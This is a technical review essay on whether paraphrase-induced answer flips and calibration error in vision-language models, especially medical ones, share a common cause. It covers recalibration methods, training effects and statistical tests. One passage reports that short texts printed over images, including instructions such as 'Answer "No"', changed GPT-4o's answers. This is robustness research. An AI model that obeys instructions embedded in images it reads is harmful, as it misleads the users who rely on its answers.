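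The experiment also shows that such shifts can arise in training, but it doesn't show that ordinary medical models acquired theirs this way. Jiang, Chen and colleagues suggest in *Knowing or Guessing* that they did, at least in part. They tested medical models on a large set of reworded questions and attributed unstable answers partly to shortcuts based on sentence structure that the models learned from their training data.

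### Stable answers that ignore the image

A model can also avoid flips by paying little attention to the X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, sorted answers with two tests: whether the answer stays the same under every paraphrase, and whether it changes when they remove the image. They call an answer "dangerous" if it is stable under rewording and also the same without the image. Their results for PadChest, with accuracy in the last column for the "dangerous" answers only, were:

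| Model | Flip rate | "Dangerous" answers | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 81.7% | 9.1% | 96.2% |
| MedGemma-4B, adapter in layers 15–19 | 43.6% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| MedGemma-4B, adapter in all layers | 23.8% | 60.7% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 1.5% | 98.5% | 82.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad with adapter | 25.4% | 44.7% | 93.0% |

These questions come from what the study calls a flip bank, and MedGemma's flip rate on them is six times its rate in the adapter study. The percentages are therefore not estimates for ordinary questions.

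Across the five models and two datasets, the flip rate and the share of "dangerous" answers had a correlation of −0.89. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because an answer that flips can't be "dangerous". If we count every answer that stays the same without the image, whether or not it flips, the published counts still give a correlation of about −0.83. Both correlations use only ten data points, which are not independent because each model appears twice.

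The label "dangerous" also covers some good answers. In PadChest, 81% of the correct answers are "Yes". A perfect model that says "Yes" whenever it has no image would therefore give the same answer with and without the image on 81% of these questions, and the test would label all of those answers dangerous. LLaVA-Rad's rate is much higher, at 98.5%, and its overall accuracy of 82.6% is close to what it would get by always answering "Yes". Sadanandan and Behzadan also replaced each X-ray with those of other patients. Depending on the model and dataset, 78% to 97% of "dangerous" answers stayed the same, compared with 26% to 77% of the stable answers that had changed when they removed the image.

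Some of these stable answers are wrong. Based on the published percentages, LLaVA-Rad gave about 126 wrong answers in this category, and MedGemma with an adapter in all layers gave about 237. The "dangerous" answers had lower entropy on average than answers that flipped but did depend on the image, so the models tended to be more confident in them. A user who sends only low-confidence answers to a radiologist would miss many of these errors.

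Such errors can occur without calibration error. Like Lane's classifier that ignores its input, a model that always answers "Yes" with 81% confidence is perfectly calibrated on this dataset. On a dataset where only half the correct answers are "Yes", the same model would be overconfident by 31 points, but its flip rate would still be zero. Large calibration error can therefore occur without flips, which limits what a common cause could explain.

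Making answers more stable doesn't always make a model rely less on the image, though. The adapter with the combined training objective became slightly more accurate on a balanced PadChest set, where always answering "Yes" would score only 50%. The adapters in *Consistent but Dangerous* seem to have been trained with a different objective, since Sadanandan and Behzadan mention only a reward for matching answers. In PSF-Med, setting feature 3818 to zero reduced flips and slightly reduced the share of answers that stayed the same without a real image, from 66.4% to 63.1%.

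Models also make weak use of visual evidence outside medicine, and on questions they can't answer from the text alone. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced an object in a photograph with something else, then asked models whether the original object was there. Depending on the model, 27% to 63% of answers were still "Yes". When the researchers removed the whole photograph, accuracy fell to near chance, so the models were using the rest of the scene as well as the question.

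### How much each cause contributes

Defenders of the boundary account can accept that large shifts exist. The two sides disagree about how much of the variation in flips comes from the shifts and how much from the margins. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) argue for the boundary account in *Predictive Entropy Links Calibration and Paraphrase Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, using entropy to predict flips in the same kind of model.

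Some of the strongest results for the boundary explanation come from FlipLens. According to its model card on AlphaNeural, the size of the margin predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.923 on held-out images from the training collections and 0.974 on each of two collections from other hospitals. This version of the model had flip rates of only 5% to 6%. When training has made most shifts small, the margin may be the main remaining difference between questions that flip and questions that don't. The margin detected answers that ignored the image only about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 0.470 and 0.519. Running the model a second time with another patient's X-ray raised the AUROC for detecting those answers to between 0.827 and 0.907.

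Large shifts caused by wording can produce many of the flips even when the margin predicts flips with a high AUROC. Suppose we apply the invented mixture of rewordings to a set of questions, 10% with a margin of 0.5 and 90% with a margin of 4. When each question is reworded once, the margin predicts flips with an AUROC of 0.81. Yet about 36% of the flips come from the rare large-shift rewordings, and about 31% happen to the answers with a margin of 4, which have 98% confidence. If only 1% of questions had a margin of 0.5, more than four fifths of the flips would happen to these confident answers, although the chance of a flip at each margin would not change.

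To measure the two contributions, researchers need the original margin and the size of the shift for every pair of wordings, including pairs that don't flip. They have recorded this data for natural images, but the medical studies mostly report averages or select flips in advance. Those studies show that wording can move a margin far enough to flip a confident answer, but not how often this happens on ordinary questions.

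## The case that calibration error has causes of its own

According to a second rival to the boundary account, models are overconfident because of how people train and deploy them, and these causes need not affect how often a paraphrase changes an answer.

The simplest argument that calibration error has causes of its own is that a model can be badly overconfident only about answers it places far from the decision boundary. A yes/no answer with a margin of 0.5 has a confidence of 62%, so if the model does at least as well as guessing on such answers, its confidence is at most 12 points too high. At a margin of 4 the confidence is 98%, which could be 48 points too high. Confident errors have large margins by definition, so closeness to the boundary, as the model scores it, can't be what makes the model overconfident about them.

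### Changing calibration error without changing a flip

Temperature scaling can change a classifier's calibration error without changing which paraphrases flip its answer. It divides the margins for the original question and every paraphrase by the same positive T, so each margin keeps its sign and each answer stays the same. The confidence for a margin m becomes sigmoid(|m|/T), which depends on T.

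Suppose a model answers 100 questions, all with margins of size 3, and gets 80 right. Its confidence is 95.3%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is about 15 points. Suppose also that a paraphrase moves the margin from 3 to −1 on ten of the questions. With T = 2, those margins become 1.5 and −0.5, so the same ten answers flip, but confidence in the original answers falls to 81.8% and the gap to less than 2 points. With T = 0.5, the same ten answers flip, but confidence rises to 99.8% and the gap to almost 20 points.

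The effect is just as large in real networks. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, without changing any of its answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan's entropy study makes the same before-and-after comparison on chest X-rays.

The proof also holds when T varies between questions. Some methods use a second network to choose a temperature for each input, and these leave flips unchanged as long as every temperature is positive. But Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that ordinary temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a prediction. Platt scaling, which computes a·m + b, moves the boundary from zero to −b/a. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the new boundary is at 1. A question with margins of 3 and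 0.5 under two wordings then goes from "Yes" both times to a flip, and one with margins of 0.5 and −1 goes from a flip to "No" both times.

The signs of a model's margins determine which questions it flips on, but the proof shows that they don't determine the size of its calibration error. Two models can flip on the same questions while one has ten times the ECE of the other. The two failures may still be correlated across questions. In the example, the model may usually be wrong on the ten questions that flip, or it may be about as accurate on them as on the rest, and temperature scaling doesn't change that relationship.

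### Margins that keep growing during training

The best-known cause of overconfidence is that logits keep growing after a network has learned its training data. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. On a yes/no question where the correct answer's logit exceeds the other's by a margin m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.127 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. A network that already gets every training question right can therefore still lower its loss by doubling its margins.

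The network gets some new questions wrong, however, and larger margins increase the loss on those errors. That loss is log(1 + e^m), which rises from 2.13 to 4.02 as the margin grows from 2 to 4. If the network is right on 80% of new questions and all its margins are the same size, its average loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39. Its confidence at that margin is also 80%, so training beyond that point makes it overconfident.

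In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that their network's error on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its loss on the same pictures rose. They also found that deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They did not claim that these factors caused the overconfidence.

In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers and tracked two kinds of margin. The predicted margin is the ordinary one. The true margin is the correct answer's score minus its strongest competitor's, so it is negative when the model is wrong. On test pictures, predicted margins can keep rising after accuracy has levelled off, and the model becomes "more confidently wrong". Muon, a training algorithm that produced unusually large margins, brought ECE close to zero on the training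 pictures but left the classifier overconfident on new ones.

*LiST* (2026) addresses the same cause by limiting how fast a network's logits can change as the input changes. A very tight limit keeps the logits small and makes the network underconfident, while networks without a limit tend to be overconfident. On the datasets the paper covers, ECE seems to have a single minimum between these two extremes.

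Growing logits can't be the whole explanation. Lane cites a proof by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, can be overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters. He also reports that a model's structure affects calibration more than its size does, and that some recent designs are among the best calibrated. The association between size and overconfidence found in 2017 therefore doesn't hold for all models.

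### Unfamiliar data

A change in the data can also make an unchanged model overconfident. Suppose the model in the example, with its confidence corrected to 81.8%, is used at a second hospital, where it is right only 65% of the time. If its margins stay the same, it is now overconfident by about 17 points, but its flip rate need not have changed.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that accuracy and calibration usually both get worse as test images differ more from the training data. In some of the newer model families it covers, however, calibration declined so slowly that the loss of accuracy probably mattered more in practice.

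Lane describes a mechanism that conflicts with the boundary account. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of many joined flat pieces. If an input moves far enough from the training data in one direction, it reaches the last piece, where the margin changes at a constant rate and usually grows without limit. The model is then most confident about the inputs least like its training data, and these lie far from the boundary.

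### Fine-tuning

Language models often lose calibration when developers turn them into assistants. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, factual and mathematical questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Models trained further as assistants were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

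The training objective may explain why training on preferred responses can leave a language model less well calibrated than pretraining does. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%, lowering its confidence on them would reduce its cross-entropy loss. A model is provably perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment of its confidence can reduce its expected loss. Pretraining pushes a model towards this state, but training that rewards preferred responses doesn't. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version that had also undergone direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour responses that raters preferred.

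Base models that reasoned step by step were, by contrast, underconfident. On school mathematics problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but it often made up only a small plurality of the 50 responses. They were miscalibrated despite making very few errors, whereas the boundary account leads us to expect overconfidence when a model's responses are split between answers.

### A preference for one answer

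Bias towards one answer affects calibration differently from the other causes, because it can make a model overconfident in that answer and underconfident in the other. Suppose a model adds 1 to every margin, which favours "Yes", but would otherwise be perfectly calibrated. A question whose margin should be −0.5 gets 0.5, so the model answers "Yes" with 62% confidence when "Yes" is right only 38% of the time. A question whose margin should be −2 gets −1, so the model answers "No" with 73% confidence when it should have 88%.

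Temperature scaling can't correct the model's preference for "Yes", because it would have to lower confidence in "Yes" answers while raising it in "No" answers. Platt scaling can, because it can move the decision boundary to offset the preference, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* explains. With a = 1 and b = −1, Platt scaling would remove all the calibration error in this example, but it would also change some answers and some flips.

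The "Yes" answers are most overconfident at a margin of 0.5, close to the boundary, where small paraphrase shifts also cause flips. Calibration error and flips would then tend to occur on the same questions, even though the preference for "Yes" caused the calibration error and the paraphrase shifts caused the flips. Anyone testing the boundary account therefore needs to check "Yes" and "No" answers separately.

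### Overconfidence in medical question answering

For medical images, the broadest recent evidence on overconfidence comes from Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, where VQA stands for visual question answering. They tested eight general-purpose models from three families on three sets of questions about medical images, VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019. The questions included both closed-ended ones, such as yes/no questions, and open-ended ones. They estimated confidence from 20 responses to each question. The results for all the questions together were:

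| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap in points | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 | 0.307 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.0 | 0.227 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 | 0.204 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 | 0.213 |
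| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 | 0.285 |

In every row the ECE is close to the average gap, so there can't have been much underconfidence in any of the bins.

Larger models were no better calibrated overall. In 15 comparisons between a model and the next larger one in its family, calibration error fell in eight and rose in seven. Prompts that asked the model to reason first, or warned it against overconfidence, didn't consistently reduce it either. Fine-tuning on medical data may not help. Byun and colleagues cite a study by Du and colleagues in which training on radiology data improved accuracy but often worsened calibration.

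Recalibration after training worked much better. Byun and colleagues applied Platt scaling only to the confidence values that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters stated in words. This reduced average ECE from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed-ended questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. It removed most of the calibration error without changing the models' answers, which answers they were most confident in, or their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

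Many of the errors were also confident. For Qwen3-VL-8B on closed-ended questions, confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.551). This may be partly because 20 responses per question give only a coarse measure of confidence. Many questions probably got the same answer all 20 times, which gives them equal confidence whatever their margins.

This is strong evidence that overconfidence is widespread and easy to reduce, but weaker evidence that it is unrelated to flips. Byun and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, so their results can't show whether the most overconfident models also flip most often.

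### When recalibration changes the answers

Recalibration can make decisions less stable if it moves the decision boundary. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* calls one version of this the "over-calibration paradox", in which recalibrating an already well-calibrated model can increase both its ECE and the instability of its decisions. Instability here means that models of similar quality disagree about the same loan applicant, which is different from a paraphrase flip.

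The evidence comes from nine credit datasets of 1,000 to 251,503 records. For each, the study trained up to 20 models, kept those that performed nearly as well as the best one, and measured how often they disagreed with it. It then recalibrated every model separately with Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression. Isotonic regression is more flexible than the other two because it fits a series of rising steps to the data.

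On five datasets where the models started out poorly calibrated, recalibration reduced both ECE and disagreement. In the study, average disagreement for applicants in the less common class fell from 13.8% to between 8.4% and 9.8%, depending on the recalibration method. On two small datasets where the models were already well calibrated, both measures rose. These datasets left only 200 and 264 records for fitting the recalibration, and the study suggests that flexible methods fitted the noise in those records.

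This can change decisions. Suppose one step covers applicants whose predicted probability of default is around 52%, and that this figure is correct. If the step is based on ten past applicants, there is about a one in three chance that four or fewer of them defaulted. The method would then assign a probability of 40% or less to every new applicant in this range, changing all of their predictions from default to repayment.

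The paradox supports the claim that good average calibration doesn't guarantee stable decisions near the threshold. It doesn't show that calibration and stability are unrelated, because the two measures rose or fell together in both groups of datasets. The result for the two small datasets is also uncertain because their test sets were as small as their calibration sets, and ECE is unreliable at that size.

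Temperature scaling can't cause this kind of instability, because it leaves every answer unchanged, but it can make calibration worse. *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) reports that it increased calibration error in image classifiers that were already fairly well calibrated. In one of them, the temperature that minimised the loss was 0.952, but leaving the logits unscaled would have given a lower calibration error.

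### A narrower boundary account

Defenders of the boundary account can accept all these causes and reply that their claim is about which questions a model is overconfident on, not how overconfident it is overall. Suppose half of a model's questions have a margin of 1, their answers often flip under paraphrase, and the model is right on 55% of them. The other half have a margin of 3, their answers seldom flip, and the model is right on 94%. Its confidence is 18 points too high in the first group and 1 point too high in the second. Raising the temperature to T = 2 reduces the first gap to 7 points but makes the model underconfident by 12 points in the second group. No single temperature brings the ECE below about 8 points, because the two groups need different corrections.

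In that model, closeness to the boundary would predict both flips and the calibration error that temperature scaling can't remove. But the opposite pattern is just as possible. If the model were right on 73% of the questions that often flip and 80% of the stable ones, the first group would be well calibrated and the second would be overconfident by 15 points.

Confident errors can also fit the account, because a model may be confident on one wording of a question even when its average margin over many wordings is small. But measuring the margin on a single wording would miss such questions, so one run of the model would no longer be enough to find both kinds of failure.

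Morosini and colleagues provide some experimental support for the reply. They changed the training objective so that margins would stay large when they altered a picture slightly. This reduced test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019 for the classifier trained with Muon and by smaller amounts for three others, with no loss of accuracy. They didn't count flips, so the experiment shows only that training for stable margins can improve calibration.

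Their theory supports the boundary account less than it seems to. They prove an upper limit on ECE that, for two answers, equals the average of e^(−m), where m is the smallest true margin within a small distance of each input. Low true margins raise this limit, but an input with a low true margin need not be near the boundary, because a confident error has a large negative margin. For the model with margins of size 3 and 80% accuracy, the limit is at least 4.06, although ECE cannot exceed 1. Nearly all of the limit comes from the confident errors, which are as far from the boundary as the correct answers.

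Byun and colleagues combined sampled or stated confidence with a second signal to help identify wrong answers to individual questions. On closed-ended questions, the yes/no logit margin was a better second signal than a measure based on how the model's responses changed when they slightly altered the image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the margin raised the AUROC by a further 0.150. The margin therefore helps identify wrong answers, as the boundary account predicts, but this result does not concern calibration error.

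The reply also narrows the boundary account, which no longer explains most of the overconfidence in the medical models. Simple recalibration removed that overconfidence without changing the models' answers. The account still claims that questions whose answers change when they are paraphrased have a larger gap between confidence and accuracy than stable questions do, even after a single temperature has corrected the overall scale of confidence.

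## Which tests can separate a common cause from the alternatives

Calibration error and flips may occur on the same questions even if closeness to the decision boundary doesn't cause both. The usual tests can't rule out the other explanations. More demanding tests can, but they require the margin and the correct answer for every question.

### Four causal structures

In the boundary account, the margin causes both overconfidence and paraphrase sensitivity. Among questions with the same margin, the model should therefore be no more overconfident on those where paraphrasing flips its answer than on the rest.

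Alternatively, a question's difficulty may cause small margins, flips and calibration error. Suppose a model has a margin of 2, or 88% confidence, on every question in a group. It gets 95% of the easy questions right and seldom flips on them, but it gets only 70% of the hard ones right and often flips. The model is then more overconfident on the questions that flip, although the margin is the same for all of the questions.

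The failures may also have separate causes. If large wording shifts cause only flips, the model should be no more overconfident on questions where its answer flips than on questions where its answer is stable. If the scale of the logits causes only calibration error, correcting the scale should remove that error without changing any of the flips.

Logit scale can still make the two failures look related. Suppose a well-calibrated model has margins of 1 on half its questions and 3 on the rest, and training doubles all the margins and shifts. Confidence is now 15 points too high in the first group and 4.5 points too high in the second. Most flips occur in the first group, so the model is more overconfident on flipping questions, until a temperature of 2 removes both gaps. The four structures therefore make different predictions about whether a model is more overconfident on flipping questions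 than on stable ones:

| Causal structure | Before temperature scaling | After temperature scaling | At equal margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin causes both failures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Difficulty causes small margins and both failures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wording shifts cause flips alone | No | No | No |
| Logit scale causes calibration error alone | Often | No | No |

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, found that a model's answers tended to be less consistent on harder problems. They measured the difficulty of 1,000 mathematics problems by the share of language models, excluding the one under test, that got each problem wrong. They then gave the tested model seven altered forms of each problem, including a translation into Chinese and a version with the answer choices in a table. Disagreement among its answers correlated with difficulty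 at 0.56 and 0.53 on the two sets of problems. Among problems the model had originally answered correctly, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.42.

Some of this disagreement came from missing answers. In one example, a model answered A three times, answered E twice, and gave no readable answer twice, so only four of the 21 pairs agreed. Bao and colleagues also didn't hold the margin between the leading answers constant, so hard problems may produce inconsistent answers only because their margins are small. Difficulty shared by all models is unlikely to explain most flips in PSF-Med, because different models flipped on largely different questions.

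### What the usual tests establish

Studies of flips usually rely on the AUROC and the Mann-Whitney test. Both count the pairs in which the flipping question has higher entropy than the stable one. The AUROC divides this count by the total number of pairs, while the Mann-Whitney test estimates how often chance alone would produce a count at least this far from half the total. Sadanandan and Behzadan use both to relate entropy to flips, so their two results are not independent evidence.

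A high AUROC is compatible with all four structures. Difficulty can produce a high AUROC by making margins small on the questions whose answers flip. The invented mixture of ordinary and large wording shifts also gave an AUROC of 0.81. Rescaling a yes/no model's logits does not change the AUROC.

Neither test uses the correct answers, so neither can show on its own that flips and calibration error are related. Replacing the answer key with random answers would change the model's ECE but not the count of pairs. Showing that entropy also predicts errors isn't enough either, because entropy predicts both errors and flips even in a perfectly calibrated model.

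Pooling different groups can also mislead. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares models' confidence with the faithfulness of their written reasoning, meaning how far the reasoning determines the answer. The average strength of the correlation was 0.47 between languages but only 0.06 within them. A correlation between flip rate and ECE across models or hospitals could likewise disappear across the questions one model answers at one hospital.

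### Small changes to pictures and questions

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested whether confidence explains why models that change their answers after a slight change to the picture also tend to do so after a slight change to the question. They ran five open VLMs (two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, plus LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision) and, on a smaller sample of 560 images, two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

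The questions came from four benchmarks. NaturalBench has 7,600 questions about everyday photographs and pairs each question with two images for which the correct answers differ, so a model can't do well by ignoring the image. SeedBench covers skills such as counting and locating objects, and TextVQA and DocVQA require the model to read text in pictures and documents.

Rosenfeld and colleagues altered each image in 27 ways. They moved it sideways by up to 16 pixels, padded or cropped its edges, shrank it to 90% of its size, rotated it by 30 degrees or printed a short text over it. A language model, Qwen3-8B, reworded each question in ten ways and translated the question into 11 languages. The vision-language models ran without random sampling, so rerunning the same input should not have changed the answer.

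On NaturalBench, 4% to 9% of the altered images changed an open model's answer, depending on the model. For 23% to 52% of the original images, at least one alteration changed the answer. GPT-4o's answer changed at least once on 93% of images, but the printed texts changed it on nearly all of those, and some of these texts were instructions such as 'Answer "No"'. Sideways shifts changed GPT-4o's answer on 19% of images, about the same as for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

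Answers that stayed the same were more often correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 78.7% of NaturalBench questions overall. The last column below follows from the published figures:

| Type of change | Questions stable under every change | Accuracy on stable questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 67% | 85% | about 66% |
| Image changes | 71% | 88% | about 56% |
| Translation | 61% | 87% | about 66% |
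| All three | 43% | 91% | about 69% |

These differences are in error, not calibration error. Rosenfeld and colleagues don't report the model's average confidence on each group, which would show whether it was overconfident on either.

One published example fits the wording account better than the boundary account, although it concerns a picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether an image contained two monarch butterflies, but "no" after the image moved two pixels to the left. As the image moved further in either direction, the probability of "yes" made large jumps across 0.5 instead of hovering around it. Rewording the question also changed the answer to "no", but the published probabilities cover only the pixel shifts. A single example doesn't show how common such jumps are.

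For hundreds of questions, Rosenfeld and colleagues also compared a change that flipped the answer with one that didn't, measuring how far each moved the model's internal activations. On average, the flipping change moved them as far or further in every layer. Both changes start from the same question, so the original margin is fixed. Under the boundary account, too, only a large enough shift can then flip the answer, so the result fits both accounts.

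The distance a model's internal representation moves is also a poor substitute for measuring the paraphrase shift. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) applied similar image changes to Qwen3-VL-2B. Printed text moved the model's internal representation by 78% of the typical distance between unrelated images but changed only 19% of answers. Rotation moved it by 9% of that distance and changed 12% of answers. Because activations can move a long way without changing the margin much, tests of the boundary account need to measure margins directly.

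### Holding confidence constant

To find out whether confidence explains the link between two kinds of stability, a researcher can calculate a partial correlation. This removes from each measure the part that a straight-line relationship with confidence predicts, then correlates what remains. Rosenfeld and colleagues report a correlation of 0.26 between visual stability and phrasing stability. Confidence has a correlation of 0.76 with visual stability and 0.28 with phrasing stability. The partial correlation is

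(0.26 − 0.76 × 0.28) / √((1 − 0.76²)(1 − 0.28²)) = 0.047 / 0.624 ≈ 0.08

If confidence were the only link, we would expect a correlation of 0.76 × 0.28, or 0.21, which is most of the observed 0.26.

Rosenfeld and colleagues used a different method, conditional mutual information. Mutual information is zero when two quantities are independent, and it detects any kind of dependence between them, including curved relationships that a correlation can miss:

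I(X; Y) = sum over x and y of p(x, y) × log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | C), is the weighted average of the mutual information at each level of confidence. Suppose a model has low confidence on half of its questions, and half of these flip under rewording and half under image changes, independently. Among the high-confidence questions, a tenth flip under each change, also independently. Across the whole set, 13% of questions flip both ways, whereas independence would give 9%. The mutual information is about 0.018 (in natural-log units) across the whole set but zero within each group, so confidence accounts for all the dependence between the two kinds of flip.

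Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how much the model's answers varied across the altered images and across the altered questions. They sorted both measures and confidence into ten bins each. Conditioning on confidence left 27.6% of the original mutual information between the two measures. They conclude that confidence explains most of the link between visual and language stability, and that roughly a quarter of the link may be direct.

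The partial correlation suggests that less remains. Mutual information grows roughly with the square of a correlation, so if all the measures were normally distributed, a drop from 0.26 to 0.08 would leave only about 8% of the mutual information. The two results may look more similar than they are because 0.08 is about 29% of 0.26. They can differ because mutual information includes curved relationships. The inputs may also differ, since the correlations use phrasing stability, while the mutual information test uses "language" entropy, a label that the paper's graphs apply to translated questions.

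Several limits of the method could also have made the remaining share too large:

- Coarse bins. Questions in the same bin still differ in confidence, and those differences can link the two kinds of flip. In the invented example, putting both groups in one bin would leave all the mutual information in place.
- Estimation bias. Chance patterns make the estimated mutual information positive even for unrelated quantities. With ten bins for each quantity and 7,600 questions, this bias can reach about 0.005. Dividing the questions into ten confidence bins raises it to about 0.053. A normally distributed pair with a correlation of 0.26 has a mutual information of only 0.035. The bias was probably smaller in practice because many combinations of bins would have been empty.
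- Noisy confidence. If the measured confidence is only a rough guide to the model's underlying certainty, holding it constant leaves part of the common cause free to vary. A correlation of about 0.90 between the two would be low enough to explain the entire partial correlation of 0.08.

Rosenfeld and colleagues say that their result changes little with the number of bins. It could still be wrong, because finer bins reduce the leftover differences in confidence but increase the estimation bias, and the two effects can cancel out. To measure the bias directly, a researcher could repeatedly shuffle one of the stability measures among questions in the same confidence bin, recalculate the conditional mutual information each time, and subtract the average from the original estimate.

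The low correlation between confidence and phrasing stability may matter more for the boundary account than the size of the remaining link. If confidence were normally distributed with the same spread for inputs that flip and inputs that don't, the correlation of 0.28 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.67 for predicting flips under rewording, and the correlation of 0.76 to an AUROC of about 0.97 for predicting flips under image changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues don't specify how they measured confidence. If they averaged it over the altered images, part of its correlation with visual stability would result from the measurement method.

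Because this test does not use the correct answers, even a perfect version of it would link two kinds of instability to each other, not instability to calibration error.

### Calibration for flipping and stable questions

A direct test has to measure calibration separately for questions that flip and questions that don't. Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, provide a general method. For any variable V, such as a patient's age, the variable-based calibration error at the value v is

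VCE(v) = |accuracy when V = v − mean confidence when V = v|

The variable-based expected calibration error, or VECE, is the average over all values of V, weighted by how common each value is. Kelly and Smyth mainly study continuous variables, but the definition also works for a variable with two values, "flips" and "stable".

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 80% confidence. It is right on 65% of the 400 questions whose answers flip under paraphrase and 90% of the 600 whose answers don't. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is zero. But it is overconfident by 15 points on the first group and underconfident by 10 points on the second, which gives a VECE of 0.12. Kelly and Smyth proved that, for a classifier with two answers, VECE can approach 0.25 while ECE approaches zero.

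They found the same pattern in real data. A small neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 was overconfident at every age, and its ECE and age-based VECE were both 20.67%. Beta calibration, which adjusts the confidence values without looking at age, reduced the ECE to 1.65% but the VECE only to 9.59%. The network was still overconfident about people aged 35 to 65 and was now underconfident about the rest. Calibrating age groups separately reduced the VECE to 2.11%.

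ECE and VECE were equal before recalibration because both reduce to average confidence minus accuracy when a model is overconfident at every level of confidence and every value of V. The medical models that Byun and colleagues tested nearly met this condition. When it holds, VECE can't show whether overconfidence is concentrated among flips. If half the questions flip, a model that is overconfident by 18 points on flipping questions and 8 on stable ones has a VECE of 0.13, and so does a model that is overconfident by 13 points on both. Researchers should therefore report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy separately for flipping and stable questions, after recalibration.

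### Comparing questions with equal margins

If a model is more overconfident on flipping questions, their smaller margins might explain it. To test this, a researcher can match each flipping question with a stable question that has the same answer and nearly the same margin. The two groups then have equal confidence, so any difference in accuracy is also a difference in overconfidence. In the example where every answer has 80% confidence, accuracy differs by 25 points, so the margin can't explain the difference.

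*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* makes a similar comparison, but between original and edited texts. In one confidence range, Qwen3-14B's average confidence was about 46% on both the originals and the heavily edited texts, but it was right on 50.9% of the originals and only 33.6% of the heavily edited texts. Its confidence was therefore about 5 points too low on the originals and 12 points too high on the edited texts. This difference doesn't show what flips add, because different questions may have fallen into that range after editing, and heavy edits may have removed information.

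Matching needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 75% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 330 questions in each group. If 15% of questions flip, it has to start with about 2,200 questions to get 330 that flip. It will need more if some flipping questions have no stable match, which is likely at very small margins because few questions there are stable.

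A single margin is a noisy estimate of a question's average margin, so researchers should match questions on their average over several paraphrases. They should use different paraphrases to identify flips, since otherwise the same unusual wording could both lower the average and cause the flip.

### Splitting the variance

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) divides the variation in a model's correctness into a part that comes from wording and a part that comes from differences between problems. For example, a model tested on five problems with five wordings each could reach 80% accuracy by getting every wording of four problems right and every wording of the fifth wrong, in which case none of the variation comes from wording. It could also reach 80% by getting four of the five wordings of every problem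 right, in which case all of the variation comes from wording.

The calculation uses the classifier's accuracy, A, and the probability, P, that its answers to two wordings of the same problem are both right or both wrong. The total variance in correctness is A(1 − A), and the part due to wording is (1 − P)/2. For yes/no questions whose wordings share a correct answer, 1 − P is also the rate at which the classifier answers two wordings differently.

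Srikanth and colleagues applied this to 7,782 rewordings that people wrote for 1,000 everyday reasoning problems. On one of the four sets, RoBERTa, an older language model, had an accuracy of 84.6% and a P of 90.1%. Wording therefore accounted for 0.0495 of the total variance of 0.130, or 38%. The rest came from differences between problems, which can include difficulty and closeness to the boundary.

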